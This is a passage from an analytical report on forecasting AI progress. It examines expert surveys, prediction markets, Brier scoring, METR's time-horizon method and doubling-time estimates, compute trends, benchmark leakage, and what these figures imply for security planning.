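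Those dates assume that AGI arrives this century. The experts gave that an 80% chance, and half of 80% is 40%, so their answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The chance would reach 50% somewhat later, probably in the second half of the 2050s.

### Prediction platforms

On Metaculus, people post probabilities and can revise them until a question closes. The community forecast is a running median that gives recent predictions more weight. Each question has resolution criteria, which are rules for deciding the answer. *FutureEval Spring Results*, an account of a Metaculus tournament, gives the example of whether OpenAI would file an initial registration statement for a share sale with the US securities regulator before March 15, 2026. The question specifies a document, a regulator and a deadline, so people who disagree about OpenAI's plans can still agree on whether it filed in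 time.

Forecasting questions about AGI have to rely on stand-in tests. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts on such questions have moved from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, even where the criteria include robotics. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction sites cover only a small sample of topics and that gaming of resolution criteria is a constant nuisance.

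### Combining the answers

Suppose three forecasters put the chance of an event at 5%, 20% and 50%. The mean is 25% and the median is 20%. A third method is the geometric mean of odds, where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Here the odds are 1/19, 1/4 and 1. Multiplying them gives 1/76, and the cube root of that is about 0.236. Converting back to a probability (0.236 divided by 1.236) gives about 19%.

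The three methods nearly agree in this case, but they can differ widely when one person is very confident:

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 20%, 50% | 25% | 20% | 19% |
| 0.1%, 20%, 50% | 23% | 20% | 6% |

The geometric mean falls so far because it treats a forecast of 0.1% as much stronger evidence than one of 5%. That makes sense if the confident forecaster knows something the others do not. If the forecaster is overconfident, one person's forecast can hide a danger that the other two take seriously. The arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness, because it hardly changes when a forecast drops from 5% to 0.1%.

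Grace and colleagues average probabilities, while LEAP mostly reports medians. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining the curves both require judgement calls. Averaging years is riskier than averaging probabilities, since a few very late dates can dominate the result. In a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, the median date for an even chance of HLMI was 2040, but the mean was 2081 (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2025). They also used the weaker definition of HLMI, which was doing most human professions as well as a typical person, so their 2040 is not comparable with the later figure of 2047.

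### Scoring the forecasts

The usual measure of accuracy for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 (0.3 squared) if the event happens and 0.49 (0.7 squared) if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

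The score rewards honesty because a forecaster who believes the probability is q but reports p has an expected score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. The score also helps explain why organisers combine forecasts. If the event in the example above happens, the forecasts of 5%, 20% and 50% score 0.90, 0.64 and 0.25, an average of about 0.60, while their mean, 25%, scores 0.56. If it does not happen, the average score is about 0.10 and the mean forecast scores 0.06. In both cases the mean forecast scores 0.035 lower than the average score, a difference equal to the variance of the three forecasts. Averaging therefore helps most when people disagree, though the best forecaster in the group may still score better than the mean forecast.

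Scores on different questions are not comparable. If one counts OpenAI's computer-checked solution to the Navier-Stokes problem from September 2026, the LEAP experts' median forecast of 60% for a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 earns a good score of 0.16, even though the solution came 14 years before the deadline. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, had put the chance of such a solution by December 2027 at 7%, which earns a much worse score of 0.86. Todd was generally more optimistic about AI than most of the panel, but his question was harder because its deadline was much earlier.

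The Brier score is also a weak test of forecasts about rare events. When an event does not happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and one of 5% scores 0.0025. It would take very many questions to show which forecaster was better, and the catastrophes that worry security agencies provide very few.

### The recent record

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they expected within six months took six to eighteen months.

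Todd's own forecasts were often too low as well. In August 2025, as a LEAP panellist, he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would reach 32% by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% by the end of 2025, and 94% by September 2026. The table compares several panel forecasts with the results so far.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by 2030 | Median expert 75%, median member of the public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
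| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming benchmark | Median expert 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Median expert 3.4 hours, superforecaster 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 8, 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

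The percentages make the programming result look like stronger evidence than it is. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out that the hard set contained 15 problems. The previous leading models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 reached 33% by solving five. Earlier models had solved three of the 15 between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total.

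The largest error was in mathematics. Todd reports that more than 1,000 researchers answered AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, and that their median date for AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced its computer-checked Navier-Stokes solution less than two years later.

Other groups did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey that asked for forecasts of benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on a test of AI research skills and somewhat low on computer use, where they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. Their one large error was on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks that is probably the most important benchmark in the survey for a security agency. They expected 62%, and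 the result was 82%.

Older forecasts hold up fairly well too. After the launch of ChatGPT, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey and judged the researchers' overall expectations to be "just right". Some forecasters have expected faster progress than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario AI 2027, estimated in July 2026 that measured progress had run at about 75% of the scenario's pace.

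### How wording changes the answer

The 2023 survey shows how much an answer can depend on the form of the question. Respondents who named a year for each probability put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each period put it 34 years away. The team assigned respondents to the two versions at random, so the groups should have held similar views. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, and gave the two equal weight to reach a combined forecast of 2047. The 17-year gap between the versions is larger than the 13-year shift from the previous survey, although even the later date was earlier than the 2022 forecast.

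The order of the questions may also have contributed to the 69-year gap between HLMI and the full automation of labour. For both questions, Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore whether anyone would adopt the automation, but respondents asked about full automation had first thought about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver. Thinking about these jobs may have made full automation seem harder.

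Even the organisers of a survey can misread its wording. In one LEAP question, forecasters predicted what panellists would say in 2030 about the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as the probability of each speed, then revised its account after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. A forecaster can be sure that a quarter of the panel will call progress rapid without believing that there is a one-in-four chance of rapid progress.

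### Who answers, and whether expertise helps

People who choose to answer a survey about advanced AI may be unusually excited or worried about it. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, made this criticism of Müller and Bostrom's survey. Only 29 of its 170 respondents were leading AI researchers by citations, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI. The AGI group was also the most willing to take part and gave the earliest dates for advanced AI.

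AI Impacts tried to reduce the problem by inviting every author it could reach and describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. Its *FAQ* reports that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than average to respond and expected HLMI earlier. Correcting for that would make the 2047 date slightly earlier. But 85% of those invited did not take part, and comparing backgrounds cannot establish that they held the same opinions as those who did. AI Impacts advises treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

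Researchers may know no more than anyone else about when AI will reach a given level, but a 2012 finding that seemed to support this should carry little weight. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared several decades of published predictions and reported that experts' dates looked no different from those of lay people. AI Impacts later traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The LEAP results so far suggest that experts do know more. The experts expected more progress than the public on most questions, and their FrontierMath forecasts were closer to the outcome, though still far too low.

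Consulting foreign policy experts, the advisers governments know best, does not produce more agreement either. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that they disagreed on almost everything about frontier AI in 2035, except that governments were failing to keep pace.

### From short questions to long ones

Forecasters can build a track record only on questions that have resolved, and most of those cover a few months or years. Security planners often want to know about the next decade or two, and a record on short-range questions does not show whose long-range forecasts to trust. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

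The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tested this in a 2022 tournament where 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about threats to humanity, including AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had resolved. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, so the result gives no reason to prefer either group's long-term forecasts. Epoch AI similarly found that people who expected AGI soon predicted 2025 benchmark results about as well as people who expected it much later.

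Forecasting skill may not carry over between subjects either. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions, but their AI forecasts had some of the largest errors in Todd's review.

AI forecasting systems now raise the same problem. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional Metaculus forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems, but by a margin far too small to be statistically significant. A government could therefore get forecasts close to professional standard within minutes. But Alexander notes that nobody yet knows how far this accuracy extends beyond the ordinary questions used to test it. A question about the first dangerous use of a new capability is unlike most questions in these tournaments.

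### What a run of underestimates justifies

The recent record gives good reason to doubt claims that AI will take many years to reach some level on a checkable test when those claims rest only on the median expert forecast. It also justifies paying attention to the experts who forecast the earliest dates. A quarter of the LEAP panel thought a Millennium Prize solution by 2040 was very likely, and a briefing that gave only the median would have omitted their view.

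Past misses do not justify moving every forecast earlier by a fixed amount, partly because the errors are not independent. If five independent outcomes each had an even chance of landing above the median forecast, all five would do so only about 3% of the time (one in 32). But scores in mathematics and programming and the length of tasks that AI can complete all rose because the same few models improved, so several misses may count as only one surprise.

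Counting forecast errors before the deadlines also gives too much weight to underestimates, because they can be confirmed early. If someone predicts 75% on a benchmark by 2030 and a model scores 94% in 2026, the forecast was clearly too low. If the prediction was too high, nobody can be sure until 2030. The survey that Epoch AI examined avoids this bias because all its questions had the same deadline, which had passed. Its forecasts were still low on balance, but by much less than Todd's examples suggest.

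The errors also vary by subject. Most forecasters expected little effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right. His own median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. If an agency responded to the FrontierMath result by moving its estimates of unemployment or terrorist attacks to earlier dates, it would be applying a correction from one subject to another where nobody has shown it is needed.

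Finally, forecasters learn from their errors, so moving their newer forecasts earlier to make up for the errors of 2025 may correct for the same mistake twice. Todd attributes his early errors to two mistakes. He hedged between the slow progress of earlier years and the faster progress since 2024, and he treated a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as a small step, when at a steady rate of improvement it is comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate. Superforecasters on the LEAP panel have also raised their expectations of AI's impact since 2025, by more than the experts have, and their median date for AGI is now three years earlier than the experts'.

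## Forecasts made by extending measured trends

Forecasters can also measure how fast AI has improved and project that rate forward. The best-known measure comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The team behind the AI 2027 scenario has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

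A measured trend depends less on opinion than a survey does, and outsiders can redo the calculation. But the forecaster still has to choose what to measure and where to start the trend line, and judge whether the trend will continue.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. It has five steps:

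1. METR collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempted most of the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no such times.
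3. Each AI model tried each task about eight times, and software scored every attempt as a pass or a fail.
4. For each model, METR fitted a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
5. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

The curve is logistic, which means it has the shape of a stretched S. In its simplest form the formula is:

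p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half. Rearranging the formula gives the task length for any other success rate, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains:

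length at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope β of 0.86 would succeed on 80% of 24-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and about 23% of eight-hour tasks. That slope is realistic, since it makes the 80% horizon five times shorter than the 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, though people often take it to mean that a model can work alone for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

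### The doubling time

METR then plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. For models released between 2019 and early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Over that period the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

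Progress has since sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold each year, compared with about 3.3-fold at a seven-month doubling time. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

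Nobody knows how long the faster pace will last. METR says an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. It saw no slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling, but growth that later levels off looks exponential at first. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 data, argued that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes. Companies could increase spending on this quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets, but not once it became a large part. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

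### From 27 hours to a working month

A common milestone is a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Reaching it from 27 hours would take about 2.6 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 167/27). That is a little over nine months at 3.6 months per doubling, or about 18 months at seven months per doubling. Counting from November 2026, models would reach the milestone in about September 2027 at the fast rate and June 2028 at the slow one. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend in 2025 and got a range from mid-2028 to mid-2031, so even the slow rate now gives a date at the early end of their range.

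The gap between the earlier and later dates determines which precautions planners can have ready in time. A government that needs a year to replace vulnerable equipment or train specialist staff would finish before the later date but miss the earlier one.

Waiting to see which rate is right would use up most of the available time. After four months, the horizon would be about 58 hours at the fast rate and 40 at the slow one. METR's estimates for single models have often been uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so a planner could not confidently tell those figures apart. After nine months the figures would be about 153 and 66 hours, a clearer difference, but at the fast rate the milestone would then be only about two weeks away. Planners would therefore be safer starting the slowest preparations assuming the fast rate will hold, especially those that would be useful anyway.

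### Figures from different task sets

These calculations start from one figure on one set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's old task set. METR lowered its first estimate to this figure in March after correcting a statistical mistake. In November, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on its new set. Comparing the two figures gives about 1.2 doublings in nine months, or one every 7.7 months, which would suggest that progress had slowed. METR's own estimate of the rate is more than twice as fast. The rates probably differ because the new tasks are harder for AI than old tasks of the same length.

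An earlier change of tasks had the opposite effect. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and retested some of the same models. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the estimated time horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the models themselves had not changed.

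Single estimates are especially uncertain near the top of the range, where there are few tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's enlarged set had 31 tasks that were at least eight hours long, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

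A better record on easy tasks can also shorten a model's estimated horizon. When METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve and pushed its 50% point towards longer tasks. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and the horizon shorter.

Errors in the human times also affect the horizons. METR's analysis suggests that the longest tasks are probably shorter than their listed lengths, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might reduce the horizons of leading models by about 30%, although METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%. But *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that METR ignores people's failed attempts, and that taking them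 into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

The doubling time is much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope, and has only a limited effect on the forecast date. If all the horizons were 2.3 times too high, the size of error ErnestScribbler considers, any milestone would come 1.2 doublings later, or about four months at the fast rate and eight at the slow one.

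If the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled, those tasks would look shorter than they are relative to the easy ones, which could change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Each doubling may also not represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard tasks were for 26 AI systems and compared this with how long the tasks took people. Among tasks that took people between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2025, so part of the apparent acceleration in those years may have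 come from the tasks rather than from faster improvement in the models. This cannot explain the fast pace since then, because recent models have time horizons well beyond 30 minutes.

Lewis (2026) objects more broadly, in *General capability*, that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like the degrees on a thermometer. Without such a scale, it makes little sense to say AI in general is improving exponentially. The objection matters less for a forecast about one defined test, since a planner can ask when a model will complete month-long software tasks without knowing how much "ability" that represents.

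The method's forecasting record is short. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, used the trend to predict a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By March she had concluded that this was much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, but it comes from harder tasks, so her forecast may still have been too low for the tasks she had in mind.

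### Trends in computing power

Other forecasts start with the computing power that goes into AI. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models had grown four to five times a year since 2010. If that continued for five years, the largest training run would use 1,000 to 3,000 times as much as at the start. Developers also get more from the same computing power over time. Epoch AI also estimated that year that the amount needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling halved about every eight months.

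Forecasters use scaling laws to link the size of a training run to a model's abilities. These laws describe how a model's errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve as developers increase computing and data together. Forecasters then have to estimate how better text prediction affects the ability to do a task, and this relationship is much less regular. A small improvement in average prediction can make a large difference to one task and none to another.

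Sarma and colleagues think that computing trends are useful for near-term prediction, because they follow from the economics of hardware and from large investments that companies have already made. Data centres take time to build, so their construction gives some warning of how much computing will be available. The trends are less reliable further ahead. Bengio and colleagues think AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research.

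### Epoch AI's combined index

A single benchmark can distinguish between models over only part of the capability range, because early models all score near zero on a hard test and recent models all score near 100% on an easy one. Epoch AI combines several dozen benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to track progress across the whole range.

The calculation resembles METR's, but without human times. The statistical model gives each AI model one number for ability (C) and each benchmark one number for difficulty (D) and another for slope (α). The expected score is:

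score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models that were never given the same test can be compared through other models that were given both tests. When models reach the top of one benchmark, Epoch AI can add a harder one and keep the same scale. Unlike METR's hours, the points on that scale have no natural meaning.

The index also shares the biases of the measures it combines. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures but not on a fourth, WeirdML V2, which tests machine-learning problems. The three mostly cover programming and mathematics, so Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check automatically.

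### Projections to 2030 in the sciences

In 2025 Epoch AI published *What will AI look like in 2030?*, which Google DeepMind had commissioned. It first asked whether investment, electricity, chips and data would allow computing to keep growing until 2030, and concluded that they probably would. It then extended benchmark trends in four fields and considered what a high score would mean for the work of scientists:

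| Field | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|
| Software | AI fixes faults, adds features and solves difficult but well-defined scientific programming problems by itself |
| Mathematics | AI acts as a research assistant that turns rough ideas into full proofs |
| Molecular biology | AI answers open-ended questions about laboratory procedures, and predicts how small molecules bind to proteins well enough to solve the current benchmarks |
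| Weather | AI improves on forecasts that already beat traditional methods, with rare events among the remaining challenges |

The projection for mathematics was much too cautious, as AI had produced famous proofs by late 2026. The biology projection is harder to judge because it covers answering questions and making predictions, which AI already does well, but not running a laboratory. A trend line can be extended only where a benchmark exists, so these projections cover the parts of science that are easiest to score.

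### Benchmarks that fill up or leak

Sarma and colleagues report that the best models often score so highly on a leading benchmark within two years of its release that the test can no longer separate them. METR's old task set had this problem by May 2026, when METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Benchmarks can also leak into training data, so that a model remembers answers instead of working them out. METR can check for this because it keeps about 85% of its tasks private. Removing the public tasks changed the horizon by no more than 10% for most models, but for Opus 4.6 it cut the horizon by 40%, from 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks. Most of the difference came from a few tasks about making programs run better, which Opus 4.6 was unusually good at, so METR considers the scores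 genuine. The result is still a warning about small samples, because a handful of tasks accounted for almost five hours of the horizon.

FrontierMath raised a different worry, about who owns a test and can see the answers. Epoch AI launched it in November 2024 as a set of unpublished problems on which the best models scored about 2%. On December 20, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%. Epoch AI disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and many of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known about its role. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open. It said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing this earlier and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

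In April 2025 Epoch AI ran its own test of the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. This does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the released model differed from the one in the announcement, OpenAI had probably allowed more computing per problem, and the two tests used different sets of problems. But outsiders could not determine for themselves whether OpenAI had cheated.

Later results make it very unlikely that access to the answers explains the general rise in FrontierMath scores. Google's Gemini 3 Pro set a record on the benchmark in November 2025, and Google had no part in OpenAI's arrangement. The 2026 proofs of open problems are even stronger evidence, because no answers existed to leak. The dispute matters more for fields such as biology, which have no equivalent of a computer-checked proof to confirm a suspicious score. Sarma and colleagues recommend that organisations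 outside the leading laboratories keep secret test questions and regularly write new ones.

### Software tasks and other work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and most real work has neither. Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. This is the best reply to the objection that the tasks are unrealistic, because it suggests that realism affects the level of the trend line more than its slope. The reply is only partial, because even the messier tasks were scored automatically.

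*Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, gives data on how the company's own researchers use AI agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of real research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses these data and similar figures from Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart are badly wrong. At an 80% success rate, the horizons he derives from METR's data are 33 times as long as those measured inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. He puts OpenAI's internal 80% horizon at only about 12 minutes and finds that it grew much more slowly between June and October than the extended METR trend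 would suggest.

The comparison has weaknesses. Naam converted these models' ECI scores into time horizons instead of using METR's own measurements, which adds a second uncertain step. He also discusses the objection that some tasks employees give to an agent may be impossible as stated. If a fifth were impossible, even a perfect model could not score above 80%. Still, these problems would have to be very large to explain a 33-fold gap. An analyst should therefore treat METR's figure as an estimate for well-specified, checkable tasks and expect much shorter horizons in everyday research.

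METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

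Software is an even weaker stand-in for the laboratory sciences. METR has found exponential trends in other fields too, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. A field that is 50 times behind and improves at the same rate will reach any given horizon 5.6 doublings later, which is 20 months at the fast rate and more than three years at the slow one. No one has measured such a trend for laboratory work as a whole, where cultures need time to grow and equipment breaks, so anyone who applies the software trend to biological weapons has to guess both the starting point and the rate of improvement.

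### Success rates and what an attacker needs

Half the attempts at METR's threshold fail, which would be unacceptable in most jobs. The table shows how the task length shrinks as the required success rate rises, for a model with a 27-hour horizon. The first column of results uses the logistic formula with the same slope as before (β = 0.86). The second assumes that the risk of a fatal mistake is the same in every minute of the task, a simpler model that *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers.

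| Required success rate | Task length, logistic curve | Task length, constant risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours | 8.7 hours |
| 95% | 53 minutes | 2 hours |
| 99% | 8 minutes | 23 minutes |

The two curves differ by a factor of almost three at 99% success, and METR says it cannot measure horizons at that level accurately. It would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at about the same pace as those at lower rates, because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. On the logistic curve, 80% success on month-long tasks would come about 2.3 doublings after 50% success, which is eight months at the fast rate and 16 months at the slow one.

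Some attackers can tolerate a high failure rate. A criminal who tries to break into thousands of companies needs only a few successes, and can usually tell when an attack has worked. But a model's attempts at the same task are not independent, so retrying helps less than it would if they were. Five independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would give a 97% chance of at least one success. METR gave the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help only with the mixed third, so an attacker could complete at most about two-thirds of the tasks. Changing targets may work better than trying the same one again.

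Other attackers may get only one chance, for example if a failed attempt would alert the defenders of a well-guarded military network. The 50% horizon overstates what a model can do for these attackers. An operation with ten essential steps, each with an independent 80% chance of success, would succeed only about 11% of the time.

Time horizons also depend on whose working times are used for comparison. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took five to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it, and that AI performance was in line with the contractors' times. A model with a 27-hour horizon may therefore be able to do only tasks that someone who knows the system well would finish in a few hours. This is a strong objection to using time horizons to predict job losses, but a weaker one in cyber security, because an intruder in an unfamiliar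 network also starts with little knowledge of it.

### METR's trial with software developers

An experiment METR ran in early 2025 showed how far AI's test results can differ from its usefulness at work. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects that they knew well. For each task, METR randomly allowed or prohibited the use of AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to make them 24% faster and still believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. Their mistake is a reason for caution about surveys in which scientists estimate how much time AI saves them.

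The result is consistent with the time horizons measured in the same period. The developers knew their projects and had high standards for the finished code, while the horizon tests compared AI with newcomers and required only a passing score. A model could do well on those tests and still produce work that an expert had to spend time checking and correcting.

The 19% figure is now out of date. METR began a second experiment later in 2025 and reported early results in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, although the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR considered this estimate unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they stayed out of the experiment or withheld the tasks they thought AI would help with most. That probably made the measured benefit too small.

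METR has since tried a design that avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that newer models help more on at least one task, but because everyone had AI, the pilot cannot show how using either model compares with working without one.

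### Models that the public has not seen

METR's main trend covers public models, but Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than those they sell, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The Axios article, published in November 2026, drew on more than two dozen sources. It also reported that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely.

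A forecast of when a capability will first exist should therefore give an earlier date than the public trend does. If a company's internal models were six months ahead and time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the internal models' horizon would be more than 80 hours, about three times the best public model's 27 hours. The six-month lead is illustrative, because the employees' accounts do not include a measured lead.

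The public trend is still a reasonable guide to what an ordinary criminal can buy. But it could become less useful even for that if companies kept their best models for internal use, because public progress would appear to slow while internal progress continued.

Independent testers with inside access can fill some of the gap. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR also acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a government wanting to check the conclusions would need its own inside access.

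## Forecasts built on AI speeding up AI research

Forecasters who extend a straight trend line assume that the forces behind AI progress will keep growing as they have. But AI now does some AI research, and if each new system does more of it than the last, the line will bend upwards. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a METR pilot study, notes that some economic models predict many years of progress compressed into months. Most near-term forecasts of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best people at almost every cognitive task, depend on this feedback loop. If it is strong, a government could have months of warning instead of the years it would expect from the trend line.

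### The feedback loop in one equation

Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips and AI does all its research. Each time the company doubles the efficiency of its software, it can run twice as much AI labour on the same chips. But the easiest discoveries come first, so the next doubling takes more work. The balance between the two effects is:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = d / 2^a

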